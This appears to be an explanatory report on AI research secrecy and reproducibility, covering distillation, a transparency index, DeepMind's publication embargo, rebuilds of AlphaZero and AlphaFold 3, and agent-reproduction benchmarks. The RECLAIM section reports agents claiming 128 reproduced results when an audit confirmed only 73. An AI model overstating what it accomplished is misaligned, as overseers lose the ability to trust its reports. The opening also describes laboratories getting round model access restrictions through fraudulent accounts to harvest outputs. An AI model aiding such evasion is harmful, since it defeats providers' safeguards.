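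Companies can do this on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

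This probably makes published methods more useful to rivals. Papers about training usually explain the procedure but leave out most of the data, some of which rivals can get through distillation. If a company publishes how it taught a model to reason and also sells access to the model, rivals can follow the published procedure and use the model's outputs as some of the training examples.

Withholding papers does not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. To prevent it, a company has to block suspicious accounts or show users less. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Distillation is also a reason to withhold weights, since anyone who has them can generate as many training examples as they like without the developer noticing.

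According to Reuters, distillation can transfer selected skills to smaller models that cost less to run, but it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is not illegal in itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, and objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. American companies stand to gain if their government restricts Chinese competitors, so there is reason for some caution about their claims. But the more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed support the general claim that distillation has become common in Chinese industry.

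### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure disclosure. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions since 2023. The Index covers each company's flagship *foundation model*, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes.

The team gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into the model, such as data sources, computing power and the pay of people who produced training examples. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, test results and risks. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company handles misuse. A company gets the point for the computing power of its final training run if it discloses the amount, whether large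 or small. The Index therefore measures whether a company discloses its practices, not whether they are good.

The researchers ask each company for a report on its own practices, score it, and discuss the results with the company. For the 2025 edition they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 sent reports. For the other six, the researchers compiled the information, with an AI agent helping to find documents they might have missed.

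The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The large American laboratories finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that they want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that contamination raised the benchmark scores the companies announced.

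The companies that disclosed the most sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM (95 points) and AI21 Labs (66 points) do not compete to build the most capable model. They may have less to lose by explaining how they build their models, and business customers may demand disclosure. This would fit the commercial explanation for secrecy, although a few companies may simply care more about transparency.

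### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

The score dropped from 58 to 40, but the two editions used different tests. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and raising the standard for several others. A company that disclosed the same information as a year earlier could lose points.

The team also scored a different set of companies, with only nine appearing in both editions. The four newcomers, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), pulled the 2025 average down. Without them, it would be about 49. The same nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so their scores fell by about 6 points, and the change in companies accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop. The stricter indicators may also explain part of the 6-point fall.

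Participation changed as well. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Many of the points in 2024 came from facts that companies first made public in those reports, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. When Anthropic and Mistral stopped submitting reports, the Index lost that source of new information about them. The public learns less as a result, which is a loss of transparency, but the companies did not necessarily become more secretive in their other publications. And 2024 may have been an unusually good year, because the average score in the first edition, in 2023, was 37.

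Some companies clearly did disclose less, however. Meta published no report on Llama 4, and AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a *model card*, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, and published a simplified six-page one three weeks later. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

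The Index is also a poor guide to whether companies publish their methods. DeepSeek scored 32 for its R1 model although it had released the weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model to reason. Most of the 100 points are for other things, such as disclosing data sources, users and safety procedures, so the score understates how much DeepSeek published that would help someone rebuild R1. The Index does not count papers, and companies' share of the papers at AI conferences has also fallen.

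A 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet. A journal version of the paper dates from 2026, but it covers the same 2025 scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its scores on models that include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors. The scores therefore do not reflect changes such as OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures, or the effects of the new laws in California and Europe.

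### Did the embargo drive researchers away?

If publishing helps a laboratory recruit, restricting it should make people leave. In August 2026 Zeki Data published figures that seem to show this at DeepMind. The laboratory hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of AI laboratories' hires for these jobs fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions.

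Some former scientists told the Financial Times that the restrictions on publishing were a direct reason for leaving, but the figures cannot show how many others left for that reason.

Much of the fall could have happened before the embargo existed, because the first figure comes from 2023 and the Financial Times reported the embargo in April 2025. The 2023 figure may also be unusual, since Google merged its two AI groups that spring and some of the "hires" could be Google Brain employees whose public profiles now named DeepMind. Zeki relies on such public information and admits that it may undercount staff. The ratio also falls when a company hires more slowly, even if no more people leave than before.

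DeepMind's staff had several other reasons to leave. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that current and former employees described large offers from rivals, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, and 60-hour weeks. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its release dates, and some employees were angry about Google's contract with the Pentagon. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues report in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that Google was also concentrating its AI leadership in California, and that researchers were frustrated that it was losing ground to competitors.

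Where people went after leaving is also evidence against the embargo being the main cause of their departure. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of these companies publishes everything about its best models, yet Anthropic was hiring 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish freely would probably have chosen a university or an open laboratory.

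It would help to compare researchers whom the embargo affected with colleagues whom it did not. In the closest figure Zeki has, specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined, whereas DeepMind gained expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo applies to generative AI, so one would expect this pattern if it drove people away. But rivals also most want to hire these specialists, so high pay would produce the same pattern. The embargo does not explain departures from the AlphaFold 2 team as easily, because that team worked on proteins. Of the 29 named authors of its paper, 13 have left. DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects over the previous year, some of them to Gemini.

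Whatever their cause, the departures make the embargo less effective. Six in ten of those who left joined one of three direct competitors. Even if they take no documents and share no confidential information, they know which lines of research were worth pursuing.

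## Can others rebuild a system from its published algorithm?

Restricting publication protects a company's lead only if outsiders could have used the paper. Several groups have rebuilt AlphaZero from its paper, without the code or weights, and one of them, at Facebook (now Meta), recorded which details it had to work out for itself.

### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure and uses each to improve the other. Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced it in the 2017 preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave the program only the rules of each game and no human games to learn from.

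The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives each possible move a probability, which serves as an initial guess at how good the move is. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the final result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, looks ahead from the current position. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its average for every move along the line. At each point on the line, the program follows the move a with the highest score on this formula, which comes from the earlier AlphaGo Zero:

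Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value of the simulations through the move so far, and P is the network's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the number of times it has tried any move from that position. Q favours moves that have done well in simulations, while the rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two.

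After the simulations, AlphaZero counts how often it tried each move from the current position and converts the counts to proportions, written π. These are usually a better guide than the network's first guess because they take account of what could happen later in the game. During training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to π, with some added noise so that it also tries unusual moves. It does the same for the other side, and so plays a whole game against itself.

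The finished game supplies the training examples. For each position, the network should have predicted the actual result z and the search's preferences π, so training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + k‖θ‖²

The squared error measures how badly the network predicted the result. The middle term is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages very large weights. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from. For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, and the program played 44 million games. This took nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's own AI processors (TPUs) to play the games and 64 more to train the network.

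### What the papers left open

A good programmer could write a working program from this description, but not necessarily a strong one. The preprint includes the learning rates, the amount of noise and the exact encoding of the board, and refers readers to the AlphaGo Zero paper for most other settings. In *ELF OpenGo*, the account of Facebook's rebuild, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared DeepMind's papers and listed several details they could not find or found ambiguous.

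The constant c in the search formula was one of these, and its value can change which move the search tries next. Suppose the search has tried the moves from some position 100 times in all. It has tried move A 60 times, with an average value of 0.2, and the network gave A a probability of 0.5. It has tried move B only 10 times, with an average value of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3. If c is 1.5, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.51, so the search picks B. If c is 0.5, A scores 0.241 and B scores 0.236, so the search picks A. The program makes choices like this many billions of times during training. Facebook's researchers tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best.

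They also had to choose a *virtual loss*. When many threads search the same tree, the program temporarily counts a loss against any move that one thread is already examining, so that the others look elsewhere. DeepMind had not said how large this penalty should be. A penalty of 1 seemed natural, and no other value they tested did better. A program with a penalty of 0.1 won 22% of its games against one with a penalty of 1.

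AlphaZero trains on positions from a store of recent games. Tian and colleagues could not find the size of this store, so they used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000 games. When playing games, AlphaGo Zero always chose the most-tried move after the 30th move, but it was unclear whether this rule applied to the training examples too. These gaps are small, but a wrong guess could waste a training run.

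DeepMind did publish full pseudocode, as it did again with AlphaFold 3 in 2024. But the 2018 pseudocode came only with the final paper in December, after what VentureBeat (2018) described as months of revisions, and Facebook had already released its first version in May. Some figures had also changed. In the preprint, training on Go took 34 hours, with 64 processors updating the network. In the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, it took 13 days with 16 processors. Anyone who had planned a project around the preprint would have expected training to take about a ninth as long.

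The final paper also reports that separate training runs reached similar strength. This is good evidence that the method is reliable when DeepMind runs it, though it doesn't show that outsiders could get the same result. DeepMind had also filed three patent applications related to the work, so a company that rebuilt AlphaZero might still have had legal trouble selling it.

### What Facebook found

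*Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues at Facebook, summed up DeepMind's Go programs as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". The researchers calculated that a single GPU, the kind of chip most laboratories use for training, would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games behind the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero. They used 2,000 GPUs instead. The main training run reached superhuman strength in nine days and finished after about 16, when the program had played around 20 million games. Sixteen days on 2,000 GPUs is 768,000 GPU-hours, which few university groups could afford.

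The project's best-known result is a record of 20 wins and no losses against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The conditions partly favoured the humans, who had unlimited time and earned extra money for winning, while the program had 50 seconds a move on one GPU. However, the program that won these games was an earlier prototype, not the product of the nine-day run. Facebook had trained it by April 2018 with a mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures. Tian and colleagues say that the prototype is not reproducible because the team changed the code during training.

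The evidence that the final model is superhuman is therefore indirect. By the end of training, the model was winning about 60% of its games against the prototype. This evidence is reasonably convincing, and anyone can check it because Facebook published the code, both models and the games from the main run.

Facebook's team then ran experiments that DeepMind had not published. AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network against the best previous one before using it to generate games, and AlphaZero dropped this step. To measure the effect, the team trained two small networks for 12 hours, one by each method. The AlphaZero version won 100 games to none, probably because skipping the tests and the waiting let Facebook's system generate games more than five times as fast.

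Tian and colleagues also found that their model never fully mastered *ladders*, long series of forced moves in Go that can run right across the board. Human beginners understand ladders after a few examples, but DeepMind had noted that AlphaGo Zero learned them late in training. Tian's team tested their model on 100 ladder situations throughout training. Its handling of ladders got worse each time they lowered the learning rate, and then recovered. They suggest in their slides that the model is strong anyway because it plays other moves to avoid ladders.

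Its general strength also went up and down more than expected, and lowering the learning rate did not fix this. In another experiment, the finished model still gained from a longer search. When one player had twice as many simulations as the other, it won 80–90% of its games as white but only 55–75% as black.

Some of the lessons were about ordinary engineering. Many neural networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales the numbers passing through the network. The team found that the usual software for this relied on out-of-date averages, which made the program weaker, and added a fix to PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. The team also mistakenly reduced the weight of the move-prediction part of the loss to 1/362 of its proper value. The program still learned to play, but it reached only the level of a good amateur and then improved very slowly. A team that stopped there could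 easily have blamed DeepMind's paper for its own mistake.

A published algorithm was enough for a large company to match the original. Facebook's prototype was beating professionals about four months after the AlphaZero preprint and six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. But the company started with an advantage, because it already had its own Go program and a software platform for training game-playing systems.

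### Volunteers and later rebuilds

People without a company's budget rebuilt the method too. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017. Volunteers lent their computers to generate games for it, and it reached superhuman strength at Go. Facebook's prototype beat it by 980 games to 18, but Leela Zero's network was smaller at the time. Tian and colleagues mention three other open projects that performed about as well as Leela Zero, and several private ones.

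Leela Chess Zero did the same for chess. In 2020, when it reached the final of a computer championship against Stockfish, Doggers wrote in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* that one could call it the open-source version of AlphaZero. DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in such a tournament. The rebuilt program was more useful than the original in that other people could run it, test it against the latest rivals and keep improving it.

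Building a strong Go program now takes much less computing power. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, which started without human games and reached roughly the level of AlphaGo after five months on seven GPUs. That is about 25,000 GPU-hours, or a thirtieth of Facebook's total. The comparison is rough because AlphaGo was weaker than AlphaZero, the chips may differ and QZero learns by a different method.

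Researchers can also now run a version of AlphaZero on small games to study the method. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, built one for Connect Four and for Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. Perfect play is known for Connect Four, unlike for chess or Go, so the team could measure how far strong play falls short of it.

### How often outsiders succeed

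Board-game systems are easier to reproduce than most AI research in one respect, because the computer generates all the training data and nobody has to obtain it from the authors. Finding out how reproducible AI papers are in general requires trying to reproduce a large number of them.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or about 63.5%. The replication effort led by Gundersen reproduced 5 of the 15 papers that came with data but no code, about half Raff's rate for a similar task. The difference may come from the choice of papers. Coakley and colleagues point out that having to choose which papers to reproduce by hand can bias the result.

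Gundersen's 6 out of 7 for papers with both code and data is weaker evidence than it looks. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

Coakley and colleagues nevertheless used the two rates to estimate how much of AI research is reproducible. In 2024, 64% of the experimental papers at the five conferences they studied had both public code and public data, and another 27% had only public data. The estimate is therefore 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%, which equals the share of papers with both code and data only by coincidence. The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Since they applied the same two rates to every year, the entire increase comes from authors sharing more.

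The result depends heavily on those 22 papers. The table below repeats the calculation for 2024 with other rates. The low and high rates are the ends of 95% confidence intervals, which I calculated with the Wilson method, as Coakley and colleagues did.

| Rate with code and data | Rate with data only | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% (6 of 7, as found) | 33% (5 of 15, as found) | 64% |
| 71% (if one more of the seven had failed) | 33% | 55% |
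| 49% (low end) | 15% (low end) | 35% |
| 97% (high end) | 58% (high end) | 78% |

The two rates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so the last two rows somewhat overstate the uncertainty. But a different result for just one of the seven papers would change the estimate by nine points. The calculation also assumes that the rates from one study hold for every conference and year, and it counts the 9% of papers with private data as impossible to reproduce. Leaving those papers out would raise the estimate to about 70%.

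Shared code does not always run, either. Coakley and colleagues cite a study by Collberg and Proebsting, who could run the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. That study did not check whether the results were right.

The share of papers with public code rose from 13% to 69% over the decade, while the share with pseudocode barely changed. Authors have made their work easier to reproduce mostly by sharing the program itself, which is the part DeepMind withheld. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since peaking around 2018 to 2021, so these trends describe universities better than the companies that build the leading systems.

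### Can AI agents write the missing code?

If AI agents could turn any published algorithm into a working program, it would matter much less whether a laboratory released its code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this ability by OpenAI researchers, gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked them to reproduce the results without looking at the authors' code. One of each paper's authors helped write a marking scheme that split the work into small items for an AI judge to pass or fail.

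The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. In a simpler version of the test, where the judge read the code but nobody ran it, o1 scored 43.4% across the papers, so it was apparently much easier to write code that looked right than to reproduce the results.

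When a paper was unclear, the agents also received clarifications from its authors, which outsiders normally don't get. The scores may therefore overstate what the agents could have done with the published papers alone.

These models are now old, and agents have become much better at programming. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have almost reached the maximum score on a benchmark that tests whether they can rerun released code already known to work. Their own benchmark, RECLAIM, is harder. They chose one result in advance from each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gave agents limited computing time to reproduce it, and grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

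When the code, data and weights were all available, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%). The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without the code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced only 4 of 33 papers without the code. The gap between its results with everything available and without the code is unlikely to be due to chance, though each agent tried each paper only once. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training, which would make the gap look bigger.

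The failures had less to do with computing power than one might expect, as unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded usually checked the new component against a published figure before using computing time on it. This suggests that a laboratory could make its algorithm easier to rebuild by publishing more intermediate results, even if it kept the code private.

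The agents also claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the AI model that audited their logs confirmed only 73, and human graders mostly agreed with the audit. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method but got a number too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent or the paper was wrong, because no humans tried to reproduce the same results on the same machines.

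The tests left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents available today would probably do better, though it is unclear by how much. The tested agents cost about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction, far less than a researcher's time would cost.

Volunteers ran a larger and looser test this summer. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, its guide for participating agents, asked them to reproduce the major claims of that year's ICML papers and noted that many AI papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and that their agents examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were fully reproducible. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some failures came from missing code or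 data and from tests on too small a scale, so the 12% is not an estimate of how many papers are sound.

Coding agents cannot recover what researchers never released. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce and then improve on 11 published algorithms. All 11 reportedly improved, each within a working day, though Suwannik did not check the code independently. One paper relied on a proprietary simulation engine, for which Claude Code wrote a simplified substitute. The agent's defence method did more than twice as well as the original, but nobody knows whether it would have done so in the real engine.

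An agent could probably write a version of AlphaZero today and test different values of c, but somebody would still have to pay for the training. RECLAIM allows at most 96 GPU-hours per paper, and Facebook's main run used 8,000 times that, although on older chips. In RECLAIM, only one of the 48 attempts at the papers that needed the most computing succeeded, and the agents used just 6% of the computing time available for those attempts. Agents have made it much cheaper to try to rebuild a small published method, but there is little evidence yet that they can rebuild a large one.

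## What happened when AlphaFold 3 was published without its code?

AlphaFold 3 is a large system, but outsiders rebuilt it from its pseudocode several times. It predicts the three-dimensional structure that molecules form when they bind to each other, which interests drug companies because many drugs work by attaching to a protein. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company it had spun off in 2021. DeepMind had released the weights of AlphaFold 2 and the code for running it, and many biologists were angry when it did not do the same for AlphaFold 3.

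### What *Nature* published

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Nature*, 8 May 2024) described the system. A user enters the sequence of a protein, DNA or RNA and the chemical formula of any small molecule (a *ligand*) that might bind to it. One part of the network estimates how each pair of building blocks is related, and another places the atoms by *diffusion*. In training, the second part receives the correct atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step.

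Diffusion models tend to invent structure, for example by predicting a compact shape where the real protein is loose. The AlphaFold 3 team reduced this problem by adding structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. Anyone rebuilding the model needs similar data, which proved expensive to produce.

The team tested the model on 428 proteins with ligands attached, counting a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than standard docking programs, even though only those programs had information from the solved structure.

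The paper's supplement included pseudocode, network diagrams and hyperparameter tables, but DeepMind released neither the code nor the weights. Instead it opened a free website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial use. Each user could make ten predictions a day and could choose ligands only from a fixed list. Researchers therefore could not enter a new molecule, such as a possible drug, although one of the paper's main claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind.

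### The objections

Ten scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, contains the letter and the names of more than 650 supporters as of 16 May. The trade magazine GEN counted more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. Wankowicz and colleagues objected that outsiders could neither verify the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims nor use the model at scale. They said that turning the pseudocode into working code with similar performance would take "months of effort" and waste time and resources.

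One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He repeatedly asked for the code during the review but did not get it. He also told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. According to GEN, they did not let him see the revised paper, although he tried several times to reach them.

The complaint about the daily limit was well founded. AlphaFold 3 gives different answers from different random starting points, called *seeds*, and the paper's antibody results used the top-ranked answer from 1,000 seeds. If each request to the server used one seed, repeating that test for a single antibody would have taken 100 days at the original limit of 10 requests a day. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, at which the test would still have taken 50 days.

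However, the server let outsiders check some of the claims. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) used the server to enter a contest in which groups predict structures that are not yet public. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting complexes of several proteins, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made a very large number of attempts.

### *Nature* and DeepMind gave different reasons

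*Nature*'s policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*). Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the exception for AlphaFold 3 in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, when deciding about code, and that when authors cannot share it, the journal works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode.

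DeepMind withheld the code for commercial reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024)). John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. That is an argument for releasing the model, so it does little to support Skipper's defence.

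Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, pointed out that DeepMind had cited the risk of unsafe use when it withheld parts of an earlier model, AlphaMissense, which predicts whether genetic mutations cause disease. DeepMind published AlphaMissense in September 2023 with its code. With AlphaFold 3 it withheld the code as well and did not cite safety.

The server's restrictions alone do not show which motive mattered more, since a ban on new molecules would hinder someone designing a poison as well as a company designing a drug. The terms DeepMind set later are better evidence, because they mainly exclude companies.

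*Nature* argued in an editorial on 22 May that private companies fund most research and that journals should work with these companies so that they submit their research for peer review. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that the journal had a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their code. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford called the AlphaFold 3 paper an advertisement.

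Both sides had a point. A paper with detailed pseudocode is much more useful to other scientists than a press release. But *Nature* could have asked for the reviewers to see the code, which would have revealed little to Isomorphic's competitors.

### The release in November 2024

While the letter was still collecting signatures, DeepMind promised to release the model to academics within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, and *Nature* published an *Addendum* (2024) to the paper with a link to the code. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but the weights were available only to academics who requested them, according to a *Nature* news story excerpted by Human Progress. Academics could now model potential drugs on their own computers without a daily limit.

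Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form limits access to the model's weights to people at universities, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations, and Google decides whom to accept. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation or use the model's predictions to train a similar one. Each copy of the weights contains an identifier linked to the request, which would help Google trace a leak. Applicants have to state who they work for but not what they want to study, which suggests that dangerous research was probably not Google's main worry.

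Google DeepMind released the code for running the trained AlphaFold 3 model (the *inference code*) but not the code for training it. The inference code is now under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but this doesn't help companies much because the terms for the model's weights are still non-commercial.

### Did rebuilding it take months?

Several groups began working from the paper without waiting for DeepMind to release the code. Most of the dates below come from *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* (Understanding AI), and the Protenix dates come from *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (Elton and Estep, 2026).

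| Model | Developer | Released | Months after the paper | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Web server with limits similar to DeepMind's (as of November 2024) |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT licence, commercial use allowed |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | 13 | Open code and weights, permissive licence |
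| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold, led by AlQuraishi | October 2025 | 17 | Released to the public |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |

The estimate of "months of effort" was about right for the fastest groups but too optimistic for AlQuraishi's OpenFold group, which had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2. The group began work by June 2024 and took more than a year. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that AlphaFold 2 had largely worked on the first training run, but the new model needed more "nursing" because getting better at one kind of molecule can make it worse at another.

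The groups also spent very different amounts. OpenFold had probably used about $17 million of donated computing by December 2025, and AlQuraishi put the cost of creating the dataset at around $15 million. The team had to generate about 100 times as much data as for AlphaFold 2, including tens of millions of predicted structures like those DeepMind had used. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues spent much less on the model they describe in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2024). They used about 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold had already published, and trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each. AlphaFold 3's training took about four times as much computing, with nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each.

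The pseudocode was good enough for the MIT team to find things they thought they could improve. In one part of the network, each layer applies two operations to its current representation of the molecules, *a*. The supplement gives this as:

a ← Attention(a) + Transition(a)

Both operations work on the same input, and their sum replaces it. Wohlwend and colleagues objected that the second operation can't use what the first has just worked out, and that the original *a* is lost, which can make training harder. They used two steps instead:

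a ← a + Attention(a)
a ← a + Transition(a)

They reported that this worked better, although they only had the resources to test it on smaller models. Without DeepMind's code, they could not tell whether AlphaFold 3 really used the first version or the supplement had a mistake in it, which a few lines of the code would have shown.

### How accurate are the rebuilt models?

Wohlwend and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests. Independent researchers found larger differences for antibodies. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compares AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and on T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise infected cells. Each model made 100 predictions for every complex, and AlphaFold 3 generally did best in every category. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody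 binding prediction* (2026) describes Boltz-2 as better than Boltz-1 but still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-2 may trail AlphaFold 3 by more than "slightly" on antibodies. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested its newest system on 334 antibody complexes and counted predictions that were nearly perfect where the two molecules meet. The new system produced 2.3 times as many as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, so AlphaFold 3 produced more than eight times as many as Boltz-2. Isomorphic chose the test and benefits from the result, but the independent studies found a difference in the same direction.

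AlphaFold 3 is not always reliable on antibodies either. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 led the other models on the FoldBench benchmark, with 47.9% of its antibody predictions acceptable and 13.4% of high quality.

Elton and Estep report that Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3. If so, outsiders took about four months to produce a similar model and almost two years to surpass AlphaFold 3. By then DeepMind's partner had moved on to a better system.

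A vaguer paper would have made the delay longer. Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing the model as the supplement described it, and they released their own model about a week after DeepMind released its code, too soon to have relied on that code.

### What companies gained

The rebuilt models saved university researchers little time, since Chai-1 appeared only two months before DeepMind's own release. They mattered more to companies, which were not allowed to use AlphaFold 3 without a deal with Isomorphic. Boltz-1 was a free alternative, and its weights, training code and data came under a licence that lets companies adapt the model and sell what they make with it.

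Drug companies also paid for some of this work. OpenFold's industrial members get early access to its models and a vote on research priorities, and they send back results from tests on private data that academics never see. Understanding AI calculates that $17 million split among 37 members, or about $460,000 each, is cheaper than licensing a commercial model. The companies would probably prefer to keep the model to themselves, but the academics building it insist on publishing it. One member, Apheris, is developing a version trained on several companies' secret protein structures, and only those companies will be able to use it.

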